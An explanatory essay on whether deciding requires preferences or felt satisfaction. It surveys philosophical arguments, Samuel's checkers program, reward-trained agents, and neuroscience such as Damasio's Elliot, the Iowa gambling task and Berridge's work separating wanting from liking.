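# Whether an AI system needs preferences or satisfaction to make decisions, and how following a reward differs from having preferences

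## The claim that a machine without wants cannot decide

Decision-making is the selection of one option from several. Philosophers, economists, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about what a system must contain before its selections count as decisions. One old and common answer is that it must have wants. A diner, for example, picks the soup over the salad because she wants the soup more or expects to enjoy it more. If all decisions come about that way, a computer that wants and enjoys nothing cannot decide. Anyone who holds this view must explain what computers are doing when they select chess moves, share purchases and steering angles.

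It is easy to confuse three questions in this debate: whether a system decides, whether it prefers one thing to another, and whether it feels anything. Answering one does not automatically answer the others. Much of the disagreement about machines is about whether deciding, preferring and feeling depend on one another.

### The argument step by step

In January 2015 the online magazine Edge published 186 answers to the question of what its contributors thought about machines that think (Rhodes, 2015, *What do psychologists think about machines that think?*). One of these essays argues that making a decision "requires wanting one outcome more than another, and wanting is fundamentally emotional". According to the essay, thinking can solve problems, but solving a problem differs from deciding, and a machine that could feel neither wanting nor fear would stay "impassive in the face of choices".

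As a series of premises, the argument runs:

1. To decide is to select an option because one prefers it to the alternatives.
2. Preferring depends on felt wanting, or on the expectation of satisfaction.
3. A mindless system feels nothing.
4. So a mindless system has no decision drivers, and does not decide.

A decision driver is whatever in a system makes it select one option over another. The conclusion contains two claims, that a mindless system does not decide and that it has no decision drivers. The first follows from the premises, provided the words keep their meaning throughout. The second is stronger and does not follow without the added premise that only preferences can drive a selection. A spam filter is a counterexample to that premise, because a score and a cut-off make it send one message to the inbox and another to the junk folder, whether or not the filter prefers anything.

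The premise that deciding means selecting by preference is also narrower than ordinary usage. *Moral Machines* (Bergen, 2015), also in the Edge collection, describes a trading machine that decided to buy millions of shares and a driving machine that detected a pedestrian and decided to turn its wheels to the left. Both machines decide in the broad sense of selecting one option from several through a process that evaluates them, though anyone who insists on the narrow sense will say they only compute.

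So far the dispute is over the meaning of a word, but the Edge essay also predicts that a machine without feeling will do nothing when it faces a choice. Bergen's machines do act when they face one, and redefining a word doesn't change that. A defender can answer that the firm that set the trading machine to work made the real choice, and the machine only carried it out. That answer moves the argument from feeling to whose goals the machine serves, which other writers have focused on from the start.

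### Four versions of the claim

The Edge essay argues that decisions depend on emotion, which it locates in the brain. Cues that signal something good or bad activate circuits deep in the brain, chiefly the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, and a person feels that activity as a pang of wanting. These circuits feed the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that compares the options and settles on one. The essay's main evidence is a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who kept his intelligence after brain damage but could no longer make decisions. The essay also argues that no numerical formula tells people whether to take an apple or an orange, so they go by a vague feeling of wanting one more. A machine without that feeling would resemble a severely depressed person who stays in bed because nothing offers any prospect of pleasure. A machine that could feel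 could also decide, though the author thinks it unlikely that anyone will build one soon.

The blog post *meh bots* (2018) presents a dilemma for anyone who grounds wanting in feeling. If the felt quality of hunger helps to cause eating, it is a natural cause, and a machine could in principle have it. If it causes nothing, it cannot be what drives human decisions either. The Edge author can accept the first alternative, but it is a more serious problem for anyone who says that machines will never want anything.

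Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex who died in 2025, argued in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* that computers have no real goals because they have no needs. In her view, people care about things because they have widely shared needs, and they accept particular goals only in relation to those needs. Her essay in the magazine Aeon, quoted at length in the blog post *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018), gives the example of a man queuing for rye bread. He may be hungry, or he may intend to test the loaf for ergot poisoning or to paint it. Each of these goals depends on a web of biological and social needs, whereas any goal that a computer follows can be traced back to a human's goal. Boden held that needs belong to living organisms and that it makes no sense to ascribe them to artefacts. In an interview that year, *Thinking intelligently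 about artificial intelligence* (2018), she said more bluntly that robots "don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do", but added that they might still find solutions that do not suit us.

Boden makes two objections. One is that computers lack needs, and the other is that their goals are "empty of feeling", a line quoted in The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025). Grass needs water but, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing, so a thing may have needs without feelings. If needs are what matter, consciousness is irrelevant to the argument, and it is unclear why a machine that must recharge itself to keep running doesn't need electricity. A commenter on *meh bots* makes this point about the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low. Another commenter replies that, by that standard,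 a rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill.

The fact that a goal came from somebody else is weak evidence that a system does not have it. One reader of *Three rules for any article on AI* observed that humans did not choose to feel hunger any more than a heat-seeking missile chose to seek heat. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues more carefully that organisms build and maintain themselves and can set their own goals, while an algorithm depends on an outside agent for its target function (the quantity it is to make large or small). This difference is real and affects whose good a goal serves and who can revise it, but it does not show that a system with a target set by someone else fails to select anything.

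*Machine wanting* (McShea, 2013) argues that logic alone cannot give a machine a want, because a want, a preference or a care is a physical thing or event, while a logical argument, however long, ends in a proposition. A machine that only reasoned would therefore have nothing to motivate its behaviour. McShea proposes that goal-directed systems have a nested physical structure, in which a small entity moves inside a larger field that directs it but leaves it enough freedom to stray and return. For example, a bacterium swimming towards sugar keeps tumbling off course, and the sugar gradient around it keeps bringing it back. On this account, human wanting would involve some mechanism that generates behaviour inside a neural field.

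McShea allows that the containing field can be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants, although he suspects that physical containment works better and may require new hardware. A running program is a pattern of voltages in a chip, as physical as anything in a brain, so no actual computer is the pure-logic machine of the opening argument. The remaining question is whether a machine has the right structure, and McShea describes that structure without mentioning feeling.

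Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, deny that a machine could ever have a will. They argued this in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and left the core of the book unchanged in the second edition (Landgrebe and Smith 2025). One of their two arguments is mathematical. In *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith 2023), they conclude that machines will never have will or consciousness, because a computer can reproduce only what someone can model mathematically, and neither can be modelled that way.

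In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) attribute the limit to human beings being complex systems whose behaviour is non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages over many cases do not show how a single case will unfold. They illustrate this with a gamble borrowed from economics, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average growth factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent per round. But a single player who keeps playing wins and loses about equally often, so their wealth changes by a factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95, a loss of about 5 per cent per round. Landgrebe and Smith call their position strict materialism and claim nothing non-physical for the mind. They think machines are limited because nobody can obtain the equations and the starting state for a brain of some 10²⁶ interacting particles.

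In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, which covers the first edition, Simon (2023) separates two aims that the word "emulation" covers. Forecasting where a particular hurricane will come ashore is very hard, but building a model that behaves like hurricanes in general is much easier. An engineer who wants a machine with human-level intelligence needs only the second kind of emulation. Likewise, being unable to copy a particular person's will would not rule out an artificial system with a will of its own.

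Their other argument is that algorithms "are not the sorts of things that can want or desire or intend", as Thomson (2023) words it in *Where this is no will there is no way*, an interview about the book. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, so it cannot want anything, but the question is whether the physical machine that runs it can. Smith and Landgrebe also hold that every AI application rests on human intentions, including the intention to produce random outputs, according to the University at Buffalo press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022). This repeats Boden's point about borrowed goals and has the same limits.

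In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that a practical intelligence working below the level of consciousness dominates human behaviour. If they are right, people select most of what they do without a felt want. That would cast doubt, even for humans, on the argument from feeling's premise that preferring depends on feeling.

### Two ambiguities

"Satisfaction" can mean a feeling, the pleasant experience that may come with getting what one wants, or it can mean fulfilment, which is only that what was wanted has come about. A father who wants his daughter to get home safely, but falls asleep before she arrives, has his desire fulfilled without feeling anything. A fan who wrongly believes that her team has won has the feeling without the fulfilment. Boden uses the word both ways in her Aeon essay. She means the feeling when she writes that the Go program AlphaGo "felt no satisfaction"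 on beating Lee Sedol, and fulfilment when she writes that the satisfaction of needs is necessary for living organisms.

Whether the argument succeeds depends on which meaning of "satisfaction" it uses. If preferring depends on expecting felt satisfaction, then a system that feels nothing and forecasts no feelings for itself prefers nothing, and the argument succeeds if the psychology is right. But if preferring depends only on expecting fulfilment, it requires only an estimate of which option will bring about the target. A chess program computes such an estimate for every move it considers. The argument then fails, because the program's lack of feeling has no bearing on whether it prefers.

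"Mindless" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a system has no conscious experience, or that it has no mental or evaluative states at all, including beliefs, desires and preferences. Under the first meaning, a mindless system feels nothing by definition, so the argument depends on the premise that ties preference to feeling. Under the second, a mindless system has no preferences by definition, so the argument assumes its conclusion and gives no reason to believe it.

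Many popular statements of the claim shift from one meaning to the other. Time's *how hard is chess*, an essay on IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, moves within a few lines from the machine's lack of happiness when it wins, to its not caring about chess or anything else, to the conclusion that computers as we know them will never have minds. The first observation is about feeling and the conclusion is about everything mental, and whether one supports the other is partly a matter for investigation. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) illustrates this with belief. Suppose a training algorithm only reduces a measure of error, with no reference to truth or representation. Some of the resulting system's internal states may still play the role of beliefs, as a by-product, because such states help reduce the error. Preferences might arise in a similar way, so a system without experience may or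 may not have them, and calling it "mindless" does not settle the question.

### Basic concepts

A *preference ordering* ranks options from most to least preferred, with ties allowed. For example, a café customer may prefer tea to coffee and coffee to juice. Theorists usually require the ordering to be complete, meaning that any two options are either ranked or tied, and transitive, meaning that this customer also prefers tea to juice. The ordering does not show how strongly she prefers tea. It also leaves open whether her preference is a feeling, a disposition to choose or something else, which is disputed.

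A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Tea might get 3, coffee 2 and juice 1. For choices without risk, 30, 5 and 0 would do equally well, because only the order matters. With risk, the spacing matters too. Suppose the customer can choose between coffee for certain and a coin toss that yields tea or juice. With the first set of numbers, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, the same as coffee. With the second, it has ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15, while coffee has 5. The numbers need not measure pleasure, which somewhat weakens the Edge author's remark that no formula can choose between an apple and an orange. A utility function is a numerical record of a comparison, however the comparison came about, and not a way to discover which fruit is better.

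A *policy* is the rule a system uses to turn observations into actions. "If it is raining, take the bus; otherwise cycle" is a commuter's policy. In modern AI systems, the policy is often a neural network, a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A policy need not contain a ranking of anything. The commuter's rule does not mention staying dry, although she may have adopted it because she wanted to stay dry.

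*Reinforcement learning* trains a system using a reward, a number that the training procedure assigns to what the system does. The procedure uses these numbers to adjust the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) uses a formal model from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which the system takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and then acts again. A good policy has a high expected total reward, which is the average of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on over the courses that events might take. The paper describes agents that "experience" rewards, but in this literature the verb means only that they receive a number. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment.

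A *language model* computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A phone keyboard does this on a small scale when it suggests "tomorrow" after "see you". According to Landgrebe and Smith, a procedure adjusts the model's parameters to fit a large body of text, and the finished model then extends its input one symbol at a time. Developers usually train such a model further, often with rewards, before releasing it to the public as an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks.

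### Four test cases

The first example is a *thermostat* set to 20 degrees, which compares the room's temperature with the setting and switches the heating on when the room is colder. It has two options and makes one comparison, which is the decision driver. It is doubtful whether such a simple process evaluates anything, and few people would say that the thermostat prefers a warm room. This makes it a useful minimum test for accounts of preference. An account that attributes a preference to the thermostat probably sets its standard too low, or else has to explain why the result is harmless.

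A traditional chess program generates possible moves, looks several moves ahead, scores each resulting position and plays the move with the best score. It evaluates its options, so in the broad sense of the word it decides. Sceptics accept this description but dispute its significance. The speaker in an interview on the podcast site Metacast says that a chess computer wants to win "only in a very weak sense", because it emulates the patterns of people who do want to win. Whether a machine decides also depends on how it works internally. *Universal Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that answers every question from a gigantic look-up table. A chess player built the same way could make exactly the same moves as the scoring program without comparing any options.

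A *system trained by reward* can be as simple as a program that learns to find its way out of mazes. The training procedure gives a reward of 1 when the program reaches the exit and 0 at every other step, and over many attempts it strengthens whatever behaviour led to the exit. No programmer writes a score for each position. After training, the engineers can switch off the reward and the policy will still work. The program may be steering towards the exit, or towards some feature that the exits in training happened to share, such as a green door. Its record in the training mazes is consistent with either.

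The last case is a *language model acting as an assistant*. When asked which of two restaurants it would choose, it names one and gives reasons, and may add that it likes the quieter place. The thermostat and the chess program produce no such statements. But the model learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people constantly say what they like, so it would produce such sentences whether or not anything in it ranked the restaurants. *Can AI systems have free will?* reports a similar objection about belief, that a system's surface outputs may not reflect stable internal states. If trivially rewording the question makes the assistant favour the other restaurant, its first answer did not express a stable preference.

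## Whether making a decision requires feeling

*Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, by the philosopher James Moor (1979), distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, a person decides just by settling on an option, as when a magician asks a volunteer to pick any card. In the broad sense, deciding also includes finding out what the options are, weighing them and choosing one on that basis. Few people deny that a computer can decide in the narrow sense, since a coin toss can settle a question too. The dispute is over the broad sense, and Moor argued that a computer had already met that standard by playing checkers (draughts).

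His example is the computer scientist Arthur Samuel's checkers program from the 1950s. No computer could follow every line of play to the end. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a polynomial that added up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight.

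Suppose a simplified version uses three features, each counted as the program's total minus its opponent's: pieces (P), pieces in the centre of the board (C) and available moves (M). Its formula is:

score = 10P + 2C + M

The program has three legal moves. For each one it works out the position after the opponent's best reply and then calculates the score.

| Move | P | C | M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
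| Capture a piece and lose one in return | 0 | −1 | +3 | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 |
| Advance to the centre | 0 | +2 | +1 | 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Sacrifice a piece for more open play | −1 | +3 | +4 | −10 + 6 + 4 = 0 |

The program advances to the centre, but this choice depends on the weights as well as the board. Samuel's program adjusted its weights by playing many games, sometimes against itself. If experience lowered the weight on pieces from 10 to 4, the sacrifice would score −4 + 6 + 4 = 6 and the program would play that instead. According to Moor, the program began as a poor player and improved until it beat a human champion.

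A coin toss selects one option from several, but nothing about the options affects how the coin lands. A fixed lookup table responds to the situation, but any weighing of options happened earlier, when somebody filled in the table. A thermostat does not compare heating with not heating or estimate what either would lead to, and it will switch the boiler on even when a window is open.

These differences show when priorities change. A single new weight changes the checkers program's choice in thousands of positions, while someone would have to correct the table line by line, and a coin has no priorities to change. The boundaries are not sharp, since a thermostat that forecast the cost and comfort of each setting for the next hour would have something in common with Samuel's program.

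### Objections to calling it a decision

Moor argues that a program that chooses moves by adding up a polynomial is making decisions, though this may look like mere arithmetic, because a human player could use the same polynomial, far more slowly, and would still be deciding.

A more serious objection is that deciding must be conscious. Moor replies that people make many decisions unconsciously. They choose food and clothes without knowing what influenced them, and companies pay market researchers to find out. A driver in heavy traffic may brake, change lanes and let another car in while thinking about something else. These examples show that a decision need not be conscious, which is slightly less than Moor concludes from them. Every decider in them is a conscious being, so a critic can still hold that only conscious beings can make decisions, even unconscious ones. The critic then has to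 explain what consciousness contributes when a driver changes lanes without noticing.

A program can make decisions even though people write and use it. Moor distinguishes the power to decide from the ability to decide. Voters give a president the power to make certain decisions, and in that sense use the president to make them, but the president still decides. People can delegate power to a computer in the same way. Samuel wrote the procedure for adjusting his program's weights, but the program's moves then depended on the games it had played.

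It matters which decision the computer has made. Moor imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided to lay off 20 per cent of the staff, when it has only worked out which 20 per cent have the least seniority. The managers chose the figure and the criterion. In Moor's view, computers cause their decisions but are not legally or morally responsible for them, and people should never let computers decide basic human goals and values.

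The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected that computers are so alien to human concerns that they would always decide on grounds no human being should accept. Moor thought this confused a lack of information with a lack of competence, and that a computer that never has an infection might still be very good at making decisions about infections. He describes MYCIN, a program with over 200 rules that recommended drugs for hospital patients with bacterial infections and could explain its recommendations. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable. By the same reasoning, a program can give weight to a patient's pain whether or not it has ever felt pain itself.

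### Acting for reasons

A system may decide in Moor's broad sense without being an agent, meaning something that acts in pursuit of goals. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assumes that agency takes several forms and argues that systems trained by reward meet plausible conditions for the most basic form, minimal agency. In another article, *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that this kind of training gives rise to goals, while supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the correct answers, does not. Spam filters, image classifiers and translation tools are usually trained by supervised learning, so on this account a typical spam filter selects a folder for each message but is not an agent.

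Butlin thinks that some systems trained by reward act for reasons. These systems have a model of their environment that represents the likely results of each action, and they use it to search ahead. Suppose a delivery robot can take a main corridor that is clear nine times in ten or a shortcut that is clear half the time. The robot assigns a value of 10 to arriving on time and 2 to arriving late. The corridor has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 and the shortcut 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the robot takes the corridor. Given the robot's goal, the fact that the corridor is usually clear is a reason to take it, and the robot represents this fact and acts on it.

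A simpler robot might store only a value for each turn, learned from earlier runs. If the customer moved to another office, it would keep making the old turns until enough failed deliveries had lowered their value. The robot with a model would need only the new address. Samuel's checkers program resembles the robot with a model because it learned its weights from play and looked ahead using the rules of the game.

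Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, in which a system selects actions by calculating the value of their outcomes. The human brain may do this for muscle movements without the person being aware of the calculations or able to reflect on them, and philosophers would hesitate to call such calculations the person's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, endorsing some and revising others. This standard is much more demanding than Butlin's, and Samuel's program probably falls far short of it. But Dung's standard does not include pleasure or emotion either. Dung also assumes that a system could meet it without being conscious, but says this is controversial.

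### Elliot

These arguments are conceptual, and someone who believes that decisions need emotion can reply that real brains do not work like checkers programs. The Edge essay relies on evidence from a patient whom Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgeons had removed a tumour the size of a small orange from above Elliot's nasal cavities, along with the frontal-lobe tissue it had damaged. The damage was greater on the right side and was heavy in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that the essay describes as settling choices.

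After the operation, Elliot's IQ was still in the superior range. He did well on tests of memory, attention and language, and on a card-sorting test that many patients with frontal damage fail. But at work he could spend a whole afternoon debating whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, put all his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner despite friends' warnings, went bankrupt and divorced twice.

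Damasio noticed only later how calmly Elliot told this story. In several sessions, a colleague showed Elliot pictures of burning houses and people about to drown. After one session, Elliot said that subjects that had once stirred strong emotions in him no longer caused any reaction. Damasio summarises the condition as "to know but not to feel", and suggests that feeling is an integral part of reasoning.

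The Edge essay concludes that such a patient cannot make decisions, and describes him struggling over what to eat for lunch or which colour of pen to use. Elliot's afternoon with the documents fits that description, as does his need for prompting to get ready for work. But most of his history does not fit it, because he chose a business partner, several investments and a second wife. He chose badly, and Damasio describes him as "unable to decide properly". Loss of feeling may have caused his bad choices, or one injury may have caused both problems separately.

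### The Iowa gambling task

Standard tests could not detect what was wrong with patients like Elliot, so Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a card game that could, now called the Iowa gambling task (*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, 1994). Players receive $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without being told how long the game will last. Each card from decks A and B pays $100, each card from decks C and D pays $50, and some cards also carry a penalty. Penalties total $1,250 for every ten cards from A or B, a net loss of $250, but only $250 for every ten cards from C or D, a net gain of $250. Even players with superior memories, whom the researchers asked to keep track of the penalties aloud, could not calculate these totals.

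Forty-four healthy people played the game, along with seven patients with ventromedial damage and nine with damage elsewhere in the brain. One of the seven, a man known as E.V.R., has a history that closely resembles Elliot's. The healthy players tried all four decks, favoured A and B for a while and then moved to C and D. The patients with damage elsewhere did equally well. E.V.R. and the other six patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B. Healthy players improved when they repeated the game, but E.V.R. did not, even six months later.

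An unusual appetite for rewards or an indifference to penalties might explain this. Bechara and colleagues therefore reversed the game, so that the penalties came at once and the rewards later. The patients responded more to the immediate penalties than to the delayed rewards, which neither explanation predicts. The researchers concluded that these patients are insensitive to future consequences of any kind. But the game measures how well people choose, and the patients were still able to choose cards.

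Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*, "somatic" meaning bodily. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) proposes that the ventromedial cortex stores links between types of situation and the bodily states, including emotions, that have accompanied them. When a similar situation arises, the link reactivates the bodily state, or just the brain's representation of it, and this marks an option as good or bad. For example, an investor who once lost money on a friend's tip may feel her stomach tighten at the next tip, before she has worked out what is wrong with it.

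The tightening stomach is a marker that the investor feels, but Damasio holds that markers can also influence a choice without becoming conscious. He writes that a number of daily decisions "undoubtedly proceed without feelings". His account of what happens without any markers is also milder than the Edge essay's. In his account, people still choose, but slowly and with more errors, because the options become nearly equal and they have to compare a great many combinations of options and outcomes by logic alone. Some patients choose randomly or on impulse.

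Bechara, Damasio and colleagues looked for unconscious markers in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They measured the electrical conductance of players' skin, which rises with slight sweating. Before healthy players could say which decks were risky, their skin conductance began to rise when they considered a risky deck, and they began to choose well. The patients never showed this rise, and some kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

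Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The original researchers had asked them open questions, such as what they knew about the game, and people often leave half-formed knowledge out of their answers. Maia and McClelland had 20 students play the game and fill in a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every 10. It asked them to rate each deck, estimate what it would earn, and name the deck they would pick if they had to stick with one. Another 20 students answered the original open questions.

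In every round of the detailed questionnaire, most students correctly identified one of the best decks so far. They reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland concluded that unconscious markers are not needed to explain how healthy people play. They did not claim to have ruled out such markers, because a player can have conscious knowledge and still choose by some other process. Because they did not measure skin conductance, they also could not check directly whether knowledge came before the bodily signal.

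Another possible explanation for the ventromedial patients' poor play is that they find it hard to give up a choice that used to pay. Decks A and B look best at the start, and one of them gives nine straight wins before a loss of $1,250. When the neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, the patients played about as well as healthy people.

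Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, reply that their hypothesis is about a signal related to emotion, not about how much players consciously know. They argue that the patients who knew which decks were bad but still chose from them lacked this signal. They add that giving up a deck that used to pay itself requires an emotional stop signal. In their response, Maia and McClelland (2005) point out that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper region that helps to select actions. A signal of value could therefore guide choice without passing through the body.

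Neither side of this dispute, if correct, would establish that deciding requires feeling. If Bechara and colleagues are right, choosing well depends on an emotional signal, but a person need not feel it. Maia and McClelland's account does not even require the signal to be a bodily emotion.

Damage to emotional circuits can also help in some games. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues gave each player $20 and 20 chances to invest a dollar on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50, so investing returned $1.25 on average, compared with $1 for not investing. Fifteen patients with damage to regions involved in emotion invested in 83.7 per cent of the rounds and finished with an average of $25.70, while nineteen healthy people invested in 57.6 per cent and finished with an average of $22.80.

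The gap was widest in rounds after a loss, when the patients invested 85.2 per cent of the time and the healthy players only 40.5 per cent. Seven patients with damage outside the emotional circuits behaved much like the healthy players, so brain damage in general does not explain the result. Shiv and colleagues note that their players knew the odds, while players of the Iowa task did not, and emotion may help in one situation and hinder in the other. The Edge essay's argument requires only that people with blunted emotions made 20 decisions in a row and made them well.

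### Wanting without liking

The Edge essay compares an unfeeling machine to a severely depressed person. The comparison assumes that the prospect of pleasure normally gets people out of bed. Experiments on rats and mice, many of them by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, complicate that assumption.

*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides the brain's response to a reward into three components. "Liking" is the pleasure of the reward. "Wanting" is the pull that the reward, or a sign of it, exerts on behaviour. Learning covers the associations and predictions an animal forms about the reward. The first two terms are in quotation marks because these processes need not be conscious, unlike liking and wanting in the everyday sense.

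Rats that lose most of their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop eating and drinking, and will starve with food in front of them. One explanation was that food no longer gave them any pleasure. *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) tested this by examining how the rats reacted to tastes. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. An experimenter can put a solution straight into a rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to seek it out. The rats that had stopped eating still reacted normally to tastes.

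In later experiments, Berridge and Terry Robinson removed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine from two regions of rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. The rats still reacted to sugar with the usual signs of pleasure, and they could still learn to dislike a taste paired with illness. Mice with a mutation that keeps their dopamine levels high pursue a sweet reward more eagerly than ordinary mice do, but they show no more signs of pleasure when they taste it.

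The pleasure of eating is not enough to make rats seek food, since the rats that still enjoyed sugar did not seek it. The mice show that seeking can also increase when pleasure does not. An animal's satisfaction from a reward is therefore separate from its drive to pursue that reward. The depressed person in bed may likewise lack "wanting" rather than pleasure, a possibility the Edge essay does not address.

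Someone who thinks decisions require satisfaction could argue that expected pleasure is what matters, and that perhaps the rats would enjoy the food but can no longer look forward to it. The experiments do not rule this out, because licking and gaping are reactions to a taste already in the mouth. But the decision would then be driven by a forecast that something good will follow, and whether the animal feels anything when it makes that forecast is a separate question.

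It is also unclear how much of "liking" the animals feel. Berridge and the psychologist Piotr Winkielman have described experiments in which thirsty people saw smiling faces too briefly to notice them. They then drank more of a sweet drink but reported no change in mood. If such a reaction counts as pleasure, some pleasure goes unfelt even in humans.

### Chalmers's Vulcan

In a thought experiment in his book *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines conscious beings who see, hear and think much as people do but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion. He calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They still have aims, such as advancing science or helping those around them. Chalmers uses the example to examine moral status. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan for convenience, and concludes that the capacity to suffer is not the only thing that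 gives a being moral importance.

Suppose a Vulcan astronomer has to choose between two telescope sites, one with 300 clear nights a year and the other with 220. She wants to map faint galaxies, so she picks the site with 300. She won't feel delight if she succeeds or disappointment if she fails, but it would be strange to deny that she made a decision or had a preference. If this description is coherent, it is possible to prefer one outcome to another without expecting to feel satisfied.

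Chalmers's Vulcan is conscious, so her case does not show that a system without any experience could have preferences. Imagining her also does not show that a brain could work that way. Elliot's case does not rule this out, even if he is the nearest thing to a real Vulcan and his life went badly. He lost much of his feeling, but his injury also damaged a region that, on Damasio's account, links situations to their value. The Vulcan lacks only the feeling and can still register that 300 clear nights are better than 220. Studies of patients like Elliot do not show what would happen to someone who kept this ability and lost only the emotions.

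### Valuation that nobody feels

The lesion studies support the limited claim that people need some signal of how good or bad their options are, and that without it they choose poorly, especially in personal matters with uncertain outcomes. The studies do not show that a person must feel every such signal, and Damasio himself proposed that some can work without being felt. The score in Samuel's program is also a signal of how good an option is. It covers a far narrower range than the human signal, which has to compare things as different as a salary, a friendship and a free afternoon, but this difference in range does not obviously involve feeling.

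Those who think that decisions need feeling can draw on Carruthers's *Pleasure and Desire*. It argues that when people imagine doing something, networks in the brain respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. That response becomes part of how they represent the outcome, and to desire something is to represent it with pleasure in this way. Pleasure and displeasure therefore play a part in nearly every decision. On this view, the signal that guides human choice is pleasure or displeasure itself, and the Vulcan astronomer would have no way of weighing her two sites.

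But Carruthers also holds that pleasure can be unconscious, as with the signal the gut sends to deep regions of the brain when it detects sugar or fat. He thinks that pleasure and displeasure represent how good or bad something is for an organism, and that such a representation can have its effects without being felt. His theory would allow the astronomer to choose her site based on pleasures she never feels, so it supports the claim that human decisions need pleasure, but not the claim that they need felt pleasure.

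A defender can argue from pleasure to feeling by claiming that unfelt signals of value depend on earlier felt ones. In Damasio's theory, unconscious markers come from the person's past emotions, and he thinks sound reasoning probably depends on still being able to feel. On this view, a driver who changes lanes without noticing may be relying on frights from years ago, and a machine that has never been frightened would have nothing to rely on. The lesion studies cannot refute this argument, because patients like Elliot had decades of normal feeling before the damage.

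Even so, the reply describes how people come to value things, and there may be other ways. Samuel's program acquired its weights from the games it played. A defender who wants to exclude it has to say that winning does not matter to the program, so its score is not a real valuation. That may be true, but the defender then concedes that the program can compare its moves and select one without feeling anything. They can still dispute whether the program wants to win, which depends on what a want is.

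## What it is to have a desire or a preference

Whether Samuel's program wants to win depends on which of the usual effects of wanting are essential to it. Someone who wants a cup of tea tends to put the kettle on, enjoy the thought of tea, keep thinking about it and judge that tea would be a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out the main theories of desire, which differ over which of these effects make her state a desire and which merely tend to accompany it. In people the effects usually occur together, so the choice of theory makes little practical difference. Machines can show some of the effects without the others. A chess program pursues checkmate but, as far as anyone knows, doesn't enjoy the thought of it.

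### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. A person can have this disposition without acting on it. For example, Janet may crave a mango but go without because she has none in the house and doesn't feel like going to the shop. She would get one if it were less trouble.

In this simple form the theory attributes too many desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who is disposed to act so as to stutter but does not want to. Many defenders therefore say that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Janet will go to the fridge if she thinks there is a mango in it, and to the shop if she thinks the fridge is empty. The philosopher Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to this version too. A tennis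 player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault may become so nervous that he serves that way, though he does not want to. Some defenders answer that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, and that producing double faults is not the function of the player's belief.

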